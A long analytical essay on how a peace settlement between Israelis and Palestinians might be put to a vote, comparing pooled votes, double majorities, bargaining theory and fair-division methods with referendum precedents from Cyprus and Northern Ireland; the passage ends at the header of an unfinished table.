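Harsanyi's theorem supports counting every person, but it does not support one person, one vote, because a vote ignores how strongly people feel. A vote matches Harsanyi's sum only if supporters and opponents of an option care about it equally on average, and no poll has established that they do.

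### Equal votes under one controlling power

Supporters of a single state with equal rights mostly argue that one power already rules everyone in the territory, so everyone should have an equal vote over it. Jacobin's *The One-State Solution* (2021) argues that one state already exists because Israel controls the land, sea and air of the whole territory, and that this state is an apartheid one. Yousef Munayyer, a Palestinian-American analyst, argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that two states had always been an illusion and that equal rights in a shared state were the only alternative that could bring lasting peace. Palestinian nationalists called for a democratic state with equal rights throughout the three decades of British rule before Israel was founded, according to MERIP's *The Question of Palestinian Statehood and the Future of Decolonization* (2022).

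A Carnegie Endowment (2023) commentary adds that Palestinians are already the majority in the areas Israel controls. The population figures given earlier support this only if the "others" are left out of the Jewish total. The argument doesn't depend on a Palestinian majority, since a minority has the same claim to vote for the government that rules it.

This is a strong argument against permanent rule without votes. It is a weaker argument for a pooled vote on the settlement, because Israel could also end the inequality by giving up control, and Palestinians could then vote for the government of their own state. Munayyer's claim that two states are impossible is therefore very important, because without it, equality could be reached either way.

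An obvious objection is that most people on both sides do not want to share a state. In the 2026 *Pulse*, an equal single state was the least popular of the settlements put to each people. Djerejian and colleagues judged that neither party would accept the concessions it requires. For *Exploring Alternatives to the Two-State Solution in the Palestinian-Israeli Conflict* (Farrington, Hinman and colleagues, 2012), seven Princeton graduate students consulted nearly 100 officials, experts and activists. They found nobody who could explain how a single state would become acceptable to both sides, though they had met both Munayyer and Ali Abunimah, a Palestinian-American writer who is one of the idea's best-known advocates.

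In Common Dreams' *Israeli Jews and the One-State Solution* (2009), Abunimah concedes that the vast majority of Israeli Jews reject a single state, but argues that white South Africans rejected majority rule just as firmly. In a 1986 survey, 83 percent of whites said they would keep white domination if they had the choice. In 1990, 2.2 percent of Afrikaners said they would accept majority rule with votes for all, which came four years later. In his view, resistance at home and isolation abroad cost apartheid its legitimacy, and the change would not have happened if the African National Congress had limited itself to what whites told pollsters they could accept. He wants Palestinians to apply similar pressure through boycotts, and to address Israeli Jews' ordinary worries about their homes, status and security in a negotiated transition.

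The South African example does show that polls can be a poor guide to what a privileged group will eventually tolerate. Ibish, a critic of the one-state movement, accepts most of Abunimah's history but thinks Abunimah overlooks a crucial difference in the pressure white South Africans faced and gives no thought to Israeli Jewish interests. The second criticism is too strong, given what Abunimah writes about the transition. The first is more convincing, because whites were a small minority in South Africa, while Jews are about half the population of Israel and the Palestinian territories and have a much better chance of holding out. White voters also approved the negotiations by more than two to one in a 1992 referendum, so even in South Africa the majority did not simply outvote them.

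Virginia Tilley, an American political scientist, argues instead in New Left Review's *Debating Israel–Palestine* that opinion changes with circumstances. In a 1995 poll that asked Israeli Jews to choose between the state's democratic character and its Jewish one, about 46 percent leaned towards democracy, and only about a fifth were certain that the Jewish character came first. About a quarter of Palestinians backed a binational state in the years up to 2003. Tilley considers that a large share, because the Palestinian Authority's whole purpose was a separate state and people had little chance to discuss anything else.

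Tilley is right that opinion can move, but it can also move away from a shared state, and she acknowledges that Israeli Jewish views had changed dramatically since 1995. A pooled vote would also settle very little if the proposal were only a slogan. Tilley admits that "binational state" had no agreed meaning, and two decades later Mondoweiss' *Liberation Is Not Integration* (2025) still describes "one democratic state" and "equal rights for all" as vague catchphrases.

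### Close numbers and permanent losers

The two populations differ by only about 400,000 people. If everyone voted with their own group, fairly small demographic changes could shift the majority from one group to the other.

The Palestinian share of the electorate matters more when an option divides the two peoples more sharply. Suppose 49 percent of Palestinians and 24 percent of Jews support an option. If the Palestinian share rises by five points, total support rises by 1.25 points (five percent of the 25-point difference). If all Palestinians support the option and all Jews oppose it, total support rises by the full five points. The pooled result is therefore most sensitive to the makeup of the electorate on options that one people wants and the other dreads, and a mistake on those options would do the most damage.

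Whichever side is smaller could also keep losing, since a group with 49 percent of the votes loses every time the other 51 percent vote together. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), calls such a group a persistent minority. Even if the majority passes laws it sincerely believes are fair to everyone, the minority still lives under arrangements it had no part in shaping. Christiano thinks this weakens the majority's claim to be obeyed, because democracy is meant to give everyone an equal say.

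Tilley doubts that the two blocs would last. Replying to the Israeli scholar Yoav Peled, who had predicted that Palestinians would gain sovereignty over the whole country, she imagines Muslims and Jews joining forces against religious extremists, and middle-class Mizrahi Jews (those with roots in the Middle East and North Africa) allying with middle-class Arabs. Israeli politics offers some support for this, since Eisenkot's fallback plan after the October 2026 election relied on Arab parties. But those parties were still a separate bloc after more than seventy years of shared elections. New alliances would also come too late for the vote on the settlement itself, which would happen when the division was sharpest and which the losers could not expect to reverse at the next election.

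The other common reply is constitutional protection. The One Democratic State Campaign, whose manifesto Jacobin quotes, would bar parliament from passing laws that discriminate against any national, ethnic or religious community. Abunimah, in *No Choice but to Live Together*, proposes that each community run its own affairs and have guarantees against domination. These protections would prevent some of the worst outcomes, but they would not give a persistent minority any influence over the army, foreign policy or immigration, all of which a majority can run without discriminating openly.

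The protection also depends on who can change the constitution. If a pooled majority can, the protection lasts only as long as that majority wants. If changes need the consent of both peoples, each has a veto, and the system no longer simply counts everyone together. Abunimah's two models differ on this. South Africa adopted majority rule without a white veto, while Northern Ireland's assembly requires support from both communities for some decisions.

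### Whether there is one electorate

Many opponents object that counting everyone together assumes Israelis and Palestinians form one political community, when whether they do is much of what the conflict is about. The Israeli historian Benny Morris argues in *One State, Two States* (2009) that the two peoples' values and aims are too far apart for a shared state. Alexander Yakobson, another Israeli historian, defends a right to national self-determination for both. A vote cannot resolve this disagreement, because someone must first decide who may take part. Political theorists call this the boundary problem.

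Palestinians who have waited decades for independence could also reasonably object to a pooled vote, because it would give Israeli Jews a say in whether Palestinians get a state.

Abunimah replies that where two populations are intermixed, Jewish self-determination means permanent Jewish power over everyone else. He compares it with the Afrikaner "right to self-determination", which The Economist mocked in 1986 as a euphemism for the same kind of power. The argument works well against annexation without equal rights but less well against two states, because Israel would then give up its power over Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, though its Palestinian citizens would remain a minority.

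A better reply is that counting the peoples separately also makes an assumption, namely that there are two political communities and everyone belongs to one of them, so neither electorate is neutral. But wrongly counting them separately may delay a shared state, while wrongly pooling them may let a narrow majority force millions of people into a state they regard as foreign, or keep them out of one of their own. Delay also seriously harms people living under military rule, so this difference favours separate counting only if something is done about the default.

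### Changing the population to change the result

A rule that counts current residents gives both sides a reason to change who the residents are. Jewish immigration adds votes on one side, and the return of Palestinian refugees adds them on the other. Births also add votes after about 18 years. Displacement is the worst case, because people driven out of the territory lose their votes as well as their homes. PCBS's estimate of Gaza's wartime population loss is more than half the current gap between the two populations.

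An Israeli who moves from Tel Aviv to a West Bank settlement has one vote in either place, so the move doesn't change the pooled total. Settlement adds Jewish votes only when the settlers come from abroad, and it removes Palestinian votes if it pushes people to emigrate. In a vote restricted to the West Bank, every settler would count as an extra voter. Settlements can also affect a pooled vote by changing which options are on the ballot. Tilley argues for one state largely on the grounds that the settlement network has made two states unworkable.

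Israel controls most of the borders, so it would have far more power than the Palestinians to shape a pooled electorate. This doesn't mean that governments decide on wars or immigration with a future referendum in mind.

One remedy is to fix a census date in the past and let only people who lived in the territory on that date vote, wherever they live now. Expelling people or bringing in new immigrants would then gain no votes, which removes much of the incentive to change the population, provided that displaced people can actually vote. It cannot restore the votes of people who have been killed. Giving each people a fixed share of the total vote would solve that, but the count would no longer be anonymous in May's sense, because the weight of a vote would depend on the voter's people.

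Choosing a date also means accepting the population changes that came before it. Before the 1948 war, Arabs outnumbered Jews in the territory by about two to one. A date in September 2023 would include Gazans who have since fled but leave out the families who fled in 1948, whose claims belong to the separate question of refugees. No starting date would seem neutral to both sides.

Other territories have had to decide who could vote on their future. In 1991 the United Nations planned an independence referendum in Western Sahara, with a voter list based on a 1974 Spanish census. Morocco and the Polisario Front, the independence movement, spent years disputing who else qualified, and the vote never took place. France had more success in New Caledonia, where it limited the roll to long-established residents and held three independence referendums between 2018 and 2021. Provincial elections there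 also had a restricted roll, and deadly riots broke out in 2024 when the French parliament moved to widen it.

A census date can protect a single founding vote, but New Caledonia's experience points to its main limit. If that vote creates a shared state, the voter list for later elections will eventually have to include people who were born or arrived after the date. Immigration and birth rates will then affect who governs, giving each people a reason to worry about the other's numbers.

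## Giving each people a veto, or having them bargain

A double majority removes most of the incentive for either people to outgrow the other. Each people's votes are counted separately, so extra births or immigrants on one side don't change the other side's count. Bargaining protects each people in a similar way, because representatives look for terms that both sides prefer to no agreement, and either side can walk away.

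### Why two peoples might count as equal parties

Israel and Egypt each decided for themselves whether to make peace in 1979, and nobody suggested a pooled vote, although Egypt had about ten times as many people. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives the right of self-determination to "all peoples", whatever their size. A double majority applies the same idea to Israelis and Palestinians, although only the Israelis have an independent state.

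This argument supports some vetoes better than others. In a July 2024 advisory opinion that Israel rejects, the International Court of Justice found that an occupying power cannot attach conditions to the Palestinians' right of self-determination. If the court is right, Palestinians may refuse a settlement that denies them a state, but Israelis have no matching right to veto a Palestinian state. An Israeli veto is easier to defend over terms that change Israel itself, such as land swaps or the admission of refugees. Any detailed settlement contains both kinds of terms, and a single yes-or-no vote can't separate them.

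The American philosopher Iris Marion Young gives a different reason in *Self-Determination as Non-Domination* (2005), which applies her theory to Palestine and Israel. One people dominates another when it can interfere in the other's life at will, even if it holds back for years. Israelis and Palestinians share water, roads and a city, so they can't leave each other alone. Young therefore wants joint institutions in which neither can impose its decisions on the other. A veto gives this protection to the persistent minority that Christiano worries about, because a group that would lose every pooled vote can still block what it fears most.

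Consent also affects whether an agreement would last. A government will struggle to evacuate settlements or disarm a militia if most of the people concerned think the agreement is illegitimate. Small groups can do great damage even to an agreement with wide support. After the Oslo accords, Hamas bombed Israeli buses, and a Jewish extremist murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. Majority support within each people wouldn't have prevented the bombings or the murder, though fewer people might have been willing to shelter or fund the attackers.

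### Power-sharing after the vote

A vote on a settlement happens once, but if the two peoples then shared a government, as they would in a single state and to some extent in a confederation, they would also need rules for ordinary decisions. The political scientist Arend Lijphart studied divided countries that had stayed democratic and described their common features in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977). In these countries, leaders of all the main groups govern together in a broad coalition. Each group runs its own affairs in areas such as schooling, receives a proportional share of seats, public jobs and public money, and can veto decisions that affect its vital interests.

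Northern Ireland's assembly uses such a veto for certain decisions. Members register as unionist (wanting to stay in the United Kingdom), nationalist (wanting to join the Republic of Ireland) or other. These decisions can pass with a majority of all members voting, including a majority of the unionists and a majority of the nationalists, or with 60 percent overall and at least 40 percent of each bloc.

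The arrangement has drawbacks. Members who register as "other" count towards the overall total but not towards either bloc, so voters who reject both labels have less influence on these decisions. Either side can also bring the government down. The power-sharing institutions did not function from 2002 to 2007, from 2017 to 2020 or from 2022 to 2024. Civil servants or British ministers governed during those years, a default that most people in Northern Ireland can tolerate. Israelis and Palestinians have no caretaker that both would trust.

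Lijphart himself thought power-sharing worked best with at least three groups, none of them a majority. With two groups of similar size, each tends to see the other's gain as its own loss, and each can hope to become the majority. The territory between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean closely fits this description.

Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. Its 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots, about 18 percent of the population, 30 percent of the seats in parliament, and required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot members to pass tax laws. In November 1963 the Greek Cypriot president proposed removing several of the Turkish Cypriot vetoes. Fighting broke out within weeks, and the shared government never recovered. Groups that accept a veto to gain independence may later stop accepting it, especially if the larger group thinks the smaller one got too much.

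None of this counts much against a double majority for a two-state settlement, because the two peoples would vote once and then mostly govern themselves.

### Two referendums

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers. On 24 April 2004, Greek and Turkish Cypriots voted separately on a United Nations plan to reunite the island as a federation of two states. The plan would take effect only if both groups approved it.

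| | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greek Cypriots | 24% | 76% |
| Turkish Cypriots | 65% | 35% |
| Both, if pooled | 33% | 67% |

The plan failed. It would also have failed in a pooled count, because Greek Cypriots, who rejected it, cast more than three quarters of the votes. The main effect of requiring separate majorities was to prevent Greek Cypriots from passing a plan over solid Turkish Cypriot opposition, which they could have done in a pooled vote.

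The two sides also faced very different outcomes if the settlement was rejected. The European Union had decided in 1999 that Cyprus could join without a settlement, and it was due to join under the Greek Cypriot government a week after the vote, whatever the result. Greek Cypriots could vote no and still become EU citizens with a say in its decisions. Turkish Cypriots would remain in a breakaway state that only Turkey recognises. Greek Cypriots had other reasons to vote no, including limits on their return to lost homes and the continued presence of some Turkish troops. Still, guaranteed EU membership made it much less risky for them to hold out for better terms.

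Northern Ireland voted on the Good Friday Agreement on 22 May 1998 under a different rule. Officials counted all its ballots together, and 71 percent were in favour. The Republic of Ireland held its own vote the same day, and 94 percent approved the constitutional changes that the agreement required. Nobody recorded how each community in the north voted, so the only evidence is from surveys and exit polls, which put support well above 90 percent among Catholics and at a little over half among Protestants.

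These figures are consistent. If Catholics cast 40 percent of the ballots and 97 percent of them voted yes, about 54 percent of everyone else must have voted yes to reach 71 percent overall. If only 40 percent of the others had voted yes, the total would still have been 63 percent. The agreement could therefore have passed comfortably in a single count even if most Protestants had rejected it.

Earlier in the process, the negotiating rules required cross-community consent. A proposal needed support from parties that together represented a majority of unionist voters, and likewise for nationalists. Negotiators could therefore test consent without labelling individual voters. The case also shows that narrow consent can hold. Republican dissidents killed 29 people at Omagh three months after the vote, and the party that later became the largest unionist party had opposed the agreement, but it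 joined the power-sharing government in 2007.

### What Israeli law requires and Palestinian leaders have promised

Israel has never held a national referendum, but a peace agreement might require one. The Knesset's *Basic-Law* (2014) on referendums applies when a government agrees to give up land where Israeli law is in force. At least 61 of the 120 Knesset members must first approve the agreement, which then goes to a referendum unless at least 80 members approved it. Some summaries, including the Israel Democracy Institute's *Basic Law*, give the threshold as more than 80. A simple majority of those voting decides the referendum, according to the Center for Israel Education.

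The law covers Israel within its pre-1967 lines, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. It does not cover the West Bank, where, by precedent, the government decides on withdrawal, according to The Times of Israel's *Referendum basic law ready for final Knesset vote*. A withdrawal from the West Bank alone would need no referendum, but the peace package in the joint polls would, because it includes land swaps and a Palestinian capital in East Jerusalem.

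Anyone entitled to vote for the Knesset could take part, so West Bank settlers could vote on handing over East Jerusalem, but most Palestinians who live in East Jerusalem could not.

The law also lets Israel extend its law to new territory without a referendum. If Israel annexed the West Bank, the referendum requirement would apparently cover that land, so a bare Knesset majority could take a step that later needed a public vote, or 80 members, to reverse. Amram Mitzna, a Knesset member whose party belonged to the governing coalition, objected that the law's sponsor wanted to make a future peace treaty harder, perhaps impossible, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes first Basic Law in 22 years*. JTA's *Knesset passes bill requiring referendum to cede land within Israel* (2014) reports that the law passed by 68 votes to 0 in a week when the opposition was boycotting the chamber.

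The referendum requirement is partly a political obstacle, because the 61 Knesset votes needed to approve an agreement are also enough to abolish the referendum on it. Few governments would want to defend doing so to voters. The requirement may also help Israeli negotiators, who can say that the public would reject a concession. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that negotiators constrained at home can sometimes get better terms abroad.

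On the Palestinian side, President Mahmoud Abbas has repeatedly promised a referendum on any final agreement, including during the talks of 2013. In a 2006 platform, prisoners from Fatah (Abbas's party), Hamas and other factions called for either a referendum or a vote by a new Palestinian National Council, the parliament of the Palestine Liberation Organization. In 2010 Ismail Haniyeh, then head of the Hamas government in Gaza, said his movement would accept the result of a referendum even if it went against Hamas's convictions. These are political commitments, and they don't specify when the vote would happen or who would run it. The 2006 platform also gave the diaspora a vote, which would change the electorate considerably.

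Together, the Israeli law and the Palestinian promises come close to a double majority, except that the Israeli referendum would count Palestinian citizens of Israel on the Israeli side. Most of these citizens support two states and most Israeli Jews do not, so which side they are counted on could decide a close vote. The same argument arose in October 1995, when the Knesset approved the second Oslo agreement by 61 votes to 59 with the help of Arab parties, and opponents complained that it lacked a "Jewish majority".

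Palestinian citizens of Israel should probably be counted with other Israelis, since Israel's side of the bargain would bind them. Excluding them from the Israeli count would deny them an equal vote in their own state, and moving them to the Palestinian count would treat them as members of a state they don't live in. Counting them with other Israelis does make the rule a double majority of two political communities rather than, strictly, of two peoples.

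### A veto when refusal costs one side less

The main objection to a double majority is that it favours whichever people would lose less by rejecting a settlement. The rule would select no option on the September 2026 *Pulse* figures, so the default would continue.

That default harms Palestinians more than Israelis, and conditions are much worse in Gaza than in the West Bank. In the INSS telephone survey of the West Bank that Yohanan reported, 96 percent named settler violence among the most significant problems they faced, 97 percent named unemployment and making a living, and 91 percent named Israeli army operations. Sixty percent felt little or no personal security. In the joint poll, 88 percent of West Bank Palestinians feared losing their land and homes, according to Wattan News Agency.

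It doesn't follow that Israelis are content. Tel Aviv University and two policy institutes asked about the status quo in the summer of 2026. The Mitvim Institute, an Israeli foreign-policy institute, surveyed Israelis as a whole for *The Israeli Foreign Policy Index 2026* (2026). JPPI, a policy institute in Jerusalem, gives separate figures for Jews in its *Israeli Society Index* (2026).

| | Status quo | Annexation | Two states or partition |
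| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tel Aviv University, July, Jews | 25% | 33% | 24% |
| Mitvim, June, all Israelis | 14% | 30% | 25% |
| JPPI, August, Jews | 12% | 38% | 35% |

Tel Aviv University asked about each outcome separately, so one person could support several. Mitvim and JPPI made people choose one, which helps explain their lower figures for the status quo. JPPI's question was also the most demanding, because it described the current situation as the only solution for several more decades. JPPI's partition figure includes 14 percent who would give the Arab-majority areas to Jordan rather than to a Palestinian state.

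Most Israelis also see harm in continuing the conflict. Tel Aviv University found that 83 percent of Jews thought continued conflict harmed Israel, up from 78 percent in March. In a July survey by INSS (2026), 55 percent of the public called the conflict a large or very large threat. But in an English translation of a July poll by the Geneva Initiative (2026), 63.8 percent of Israelis call the status quo good for Israel and 14.8 percent call it bad. That is hard to reconcile with Tel Aviv University's survey of the same week, or with an earlier Geneva Initiative poll in which 56 percent called the status quo bad. The translator may have swapped the two answers. Until someone checks the Hebrew questionnaire, the figure can't support the objection.

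The other polls support a more limited version of this claim. A people can keep the status quo without liking it if its members disagree about what should replace it. Only 25 percent of Israeli Jews supported the status quo in July, but 47 percent thought it was the most likely future. People who want annexation and people who want to wait would both vote against two states, so the status quo would survive despite its low support.

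Waiting also lets people avoid a hard choice. JPPI asked Jews whether they would rather keep a Jewish majority but give up territory, or have sovereignty over all the land without a Jewish majority. Among those who favoured full annexation, 28 percent didn't know which they preferred. Al-Quds' *Israeli Poll* (2026) reported a December 2025 survey at Reichman University, whose researchers similarly concluded that the public wanted to avoid decisive choices.

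Taking away the default might not produce a compromise. In the July survey, Tel Aviv University asked people to choose one eventual solution they could accept, without offering the status quo. Two states got 26 percent among Jews, two points more than in the separate question. Annexation got 42 percent, nine points more, and 27 percent didn't know. The two questions have different formats, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that without the option of waiting, Jews are more likely to turn to annexation than to partition. In 2024, 55 percent of Jews chose a regional peace over a regional war, but that choice offered a larger benefit and a much worse alternative.

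A double majority gives each people a veto over a peace agreement, but either side can still change the default or make the conflict worse without the other's consent. Israel has far more power to change the default. It can build settlements in the West Bank, and in July 63 percent of Israeli Jews supported expanding them on the ground that the Jewish people have a right to the land. Hamas also changed the default by attacking Israel in October 2023.

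The same problem exists within each people. In Wattan's account of the joint poll, 63 percent of Gazans supported Trump's plan for ending the war, compared with 40 percent of West Bankers. On disarming Hamas, the figures were 53 and 23 percent. Gazans may be readier to accept these terms because they are worst off without an agreement, though the plan's focus on Gaza may also explain the difference. Only 35 percent of all Palestinians supported disarmament, so a single Palestinian vote would let West Bankers block a term that most Gazans accept. Giving Gaza its own veto would prevent West Bankers from imposing terms that Gazans reject, but every added veto makes agreement less likely.

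A better remedy is to keep the veto but improve the conditions that apply until an agreement passes. An interim regime could, for example, halt settlement building, guarantee movement and aid, and continue joint action against armed attacks. Each people could then refuse a bad agreement without leaving the other in the present situation. However, someone would have to impose and enforce the interim terms. If both peoples had to approve them first, either could veto them and keep the present situation in place.

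### Bargaining from the default

In bargaining theory, the default appears as the disagreement point, meaning what each party gets if talks fail. The mathematician John Nash set out the standard theory in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He asked what two reasonable parties should agree on and proposed four conditions:

- No other available agreement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
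- If the parties' positions are exactly alike, they get the same.
- Changing the scale on which a party measures its utility does not change the agreement.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Nash proved that only one solution meets all four. The parties should choose the agreement with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. If u is a party's utility from an agreement and d its utility from the default, they maximize

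(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Suppose Israel and the Palestinians can choose among four packages, and each side scores every package from 0 to 100. The scores are invented. In the first case, both sides rate the default at 20. In the second, Israel still rates it at 20, but a war has cut the Palestinian rating to 0.

| Package | Israel's score | Palestinian score | Product, defaults 20 and 20 | Product, defaults 20 and 0 |
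| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 60 | 20 × 40 = 800 | 20 × 60 = 1,200 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 30 × 30 = **900** | 30 × 50 = 1,500 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 40 × 20 = 800 | 40 × 40 = **1,600** |
| D | 70 | 30 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 50 × 30 = 1,500 |

Before the war, the solution is package B. Afterwards it is package C, which is 10 points better for Israel and 10 points worse for the Palestinians. Neither side has changed its mind about any package, but the Palestinians now have more to lose from having no agreement, so the formula gives them worse terms.

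Nash's method has one large advantage over Harsanyi's sum, which is that it doesn't require comparing one party's utility with the other's. If the Palestinians doubled all their scores, including the score for the default, every product would double and the same package would win. In the example of Dana and Samir, doubling one person's weight in the sum could change the winner.

The shift from B to C is plausible as a prediction of what hard bargaining produces, but troubling as a standard of fairness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls denied that giving people what their threats can secure is a conception of justice. If negotiators know that the outcome will follow the formula, each side also gains by making the default worse for the other, through closures and land seizures or through rocket fire. Nash examined such threats in a second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative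 Games* (1953), in which the parties first choose what they will do if talks fail, then bargain with those choices as the default.

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, tried to repair this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argued that bargaining should start from a position that excludes gains made by worsening someone else's situation. Here, that starting point would leave out the effects of occupation and of attacks on civilians. This is a large improvement, but it gives up much of what made bargaining attractive, because someone would have to rule on which losses since 1948 or 1967 were unjust. Israelis and Palestinians disagree about that, and it is a large part of their dispute.

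Treating each people as a single bargainer also ignores the divisions within it. A third of Israeli Jews support annexation and a quarter support two states, so "Israel's score" for a two-state agreement has to combine the scores of people who want it and people who dread it. Averaging those scores requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which Nash avoided. In practice governments bargain, and their scores may depend more on holding a coalition together than on what their publics want.

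### Dividing the issues instead

The adjusted winner method, which the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor described in *Fair Division* (1996), does not use the disagreement point. Each side spreads 100 points over the disputed issues according to how much it cares about winning each one, and the side that gives an issue more points wins it. If one side is then ahead, it hands over issues, or parts of issues, until both have the same total by their own scoring. It starts with the issue where its points exceed the other side's by the smallest ratio, because it gives up the fewest points there for each point the other side gains.

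Here is an example with invented points.

| Issue | Israel | Palestinians | First winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 45 | 15 | Israel |
| Refugees | 30 | 20 | Israel |
| Jerusalem | 15 | 30 | Palestinians |
| Borders and settlements | 10 | 35 | Palestinians |

Israel starts with 75 of its own points and the Palestinians with 65 of theirs. The ratio of Israeli to Palestinian points is lower on refugees (30 to 20) than on security (45 to 15), so Israel gives way on refugees first. If it concedes a fifth of that issue, it loses 6 points, the Palestinians gain 4, and both sides end on 69. A fifth of the refugee issue might mean admitting a limited number of families.

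Both sides get more than half of what they wanted because they care most about different things. Brams and Taylor proved that, if both sides assign their points honestly, neither would prefer the other's share, no other division would be better for both, and at most one issue has to be split. A people living under a terrible default doesn't get worse terms because of it, which is a clear advantage over the Nash solution.

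The political scientist Tansa George Massoud applied the method to the Israeli–Palestinian talks in *Fair Division, Adjusted Winner Procedure (AW), and the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (2000). He took the issues the Oslo accords had left for a final agreement, such as Jerusalem, refugees and settlements, and used experts' judgements of how much each mattered to the two sides. The exercise shows how negotiators could trade across issues instead of splitting every one down the middle. It is weaker evidence that the resulting settlement would be acceptable. The method always gives each side at least half of its points, so the result was bound to look even. The doubtful steps are letting outsiders assign the points and treating the issues as separable. A border through Jerusalem affects security, for instance, so the value of winning one issue depends on who wins the other.

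Real negotiators would also have a reason to lie. Suppose Israel learns the Palestinian points in the example. It needs only a little over 15 points to win security and a little over 20 to win refugees, so it reports 21 and 25, and puts 27 on each of the other two issues. Israel then appears to start with 46 points against 65, so the Palestinians must give up a third of Jerusalem. On the reported points, the result looks fair, with 55 for each side. By its true priorities, Israel has 80 points, up from 69, while the Palestinians have 55. Palestinian negotiators could also misreport their priorities, and if both sides did so without good information, they could end up worse off than if both had told the truth.

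The stronger side also doesn't have to take part. If Israel's government values the default at more than 69 points on the same scale, it will refuse. The method leaves the default out of the calculation, but each side still compares the result with the default before signing.

### Issues that people refuse to trade

Nash's solution and adjusted winner both assume that a large enough gain on one issue can make up for a loss on another. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki tested this assumption in experiments with 601 Jewish settlers, 719 Palestinian refugees and 535 Palestinian students. The researchers first identified participants who held an issue sacred, meaning that they refused to trade it for any benefit. For settlers the issue was land, and for Palestinians it was the refugees'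 right of return or sovereignty over Jerusalem.

Each participant then judged one randomly assigned version of a hypothetical peace agreement. The basic version required a concession on the issue. A second version added a material benefit, such as large sums in aid. In the third, the other side instead gave up something it held sacred. Settlers, for example, heard that Palestinians would renounce the right of return.

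As an economist would expect, the material benefit softened opposition among people who didn't regard the issue as sacred. Those who did regard it as sacred reacted with more anger or disgust and more support for violence than people who heard the basic version. To them, the money looked like a bribe for betraying something they had no right to sell. The other side's sacrifice, by contrast, reduced their hostility.

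Interviews with leaders fit this pattern. In *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (2007), Atran, Robert Axelrod and Richard Davis describe asking Mousa Abu Marzook, a senior Hamas official, about trading the right of return for generous American aid. He refused angrily. When they suggested an Israeli apology for the events of 1948, he said it would be a beginning, but not enough unless something was done about the lost homes and land. Netanyahu, then in opposition, was open to Palestinians recognising the Jewish people's right to a state, but wanted proof that they meant it, including changes to Palestinian textbooks.

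The experiments measured outrage and support for violence more than willingness to accept a deal, and people who were less outraged might still have voted no. Settlers and refugees also aren't typical of the two publics. The sacrifices weren't purely symbolic, since a Palestinian promise to give up the right of return would have practical value for any Israeli who fears losing a Jewish majority. People may also exaggerate how absolute their values are. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that many people who said they would never trade a value would do so when the harm to it was small or unlikely.

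The 2024 incentive experiments in the *Pulse* are also less encouraging about symbolic exchanges, since the paired acknowledgements of each people's ties to the land didn't win a majority on either side. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier experiments, where the main effect appeared when the researchers separated out people with a sacred attachment to the terms. The *Pulse* averaged over everyone, including people without one.

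If the finding holds, both formulas fail. Nash's solution requires a kind of utility scale that a person who would accept no gain in exchange for the Temple Mount doesn't have. Adjusted winner still gives an answer, but it can be a terrible one. If each side put all 100 points on the Temple Mount, the method would give each half of it and record 50 points apiece, even though both might have sworn never to accept half. A negotiator would do better to find out first which issues people hold sacred and what acknowledgement they want from the other side, and to offer money only for things they are willing to trade, such as housing, water and jobs.

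## Counting refugees and diasporas

An agreement that limits the return of refugees would bind millions of Palestinians who live outside the territory. They would have no vote on it if only residents could vote, whether the rule was a pooled count or a double majority. Both rules require a list of voters, but neither determines who belongs on it.

### Who decides who decides

The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings described the boundary problem in 1956: "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people." The American political scientist Robert Dahl complained in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that democratic theorists had mostly ignored the question. Frederick Whelan, another American theorist, concluded in a 1983 essay that no democratic procedure can answer it.

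One candidate is the all-affected principle, under which anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to people's wish for some control over the forces that shape their lives.

Whelan saw that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. An Israeli withdrawal from the West Bank would affect settlers most, while a decision to admit refugees would affect families in Lebanon. The philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this circularity in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) by including everyone who could be affected by any possible outcome. He accepts that this gives nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. In *Democratically Binding*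 (2011) he still thinks an unlimited franchise would be justifiable in an ideal world, and he would limit what voters may decide rather than who may vote.

Taken literally, Goodin's version would give a vote to every Egyptian, since Egypt borders Gaza, and more than 100 million Egyptians would outvote Israelis and Palestinians together. Weighted votes could prevent that. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule under which a person's voting weight grows with how much the decision affects them. But someone would have to measure the effects, and the rule would presumably give a family in a Gaza tent camp more weight than a family in Tel Aviv, which few Israelis would accept.

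The other candidate is the subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone who must obey the resulting authority. It looks narrower, because a state's laws mostly bind its residents. The Canadian political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that it is just as wide, because a state threatens outsiders with force if they cross its border without permission and therefore owes them a say in how it runs that border. The British philosopher David Miller replied in 2010 that a border does not coerce outsiders, because it prevents them from doing one thing but leaves them free to do others, rather than forcing them into a particular course.

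Miller's distinction is convincing for a New Zealander who would like to live in Tel Aviv, but much less so for a stateless refugee in Lebanon, who has no country to go back to and whom Lebanese law bars from many professions. Still, Abizadeh's argument supports only a say over the border, not a vote on everything in a settlement.

A chapter in *Empowering Affected Interests* (2024) concludes that neither principle can solve the boundary problem in every case, because each matters only as a means to values such as equality, self-determination and peace. That seems right, and it means arguing separately about whether to count each group.

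### How many people are outside the count

| Group | Approximate number | Would the settlement affect them? | Would they live under it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
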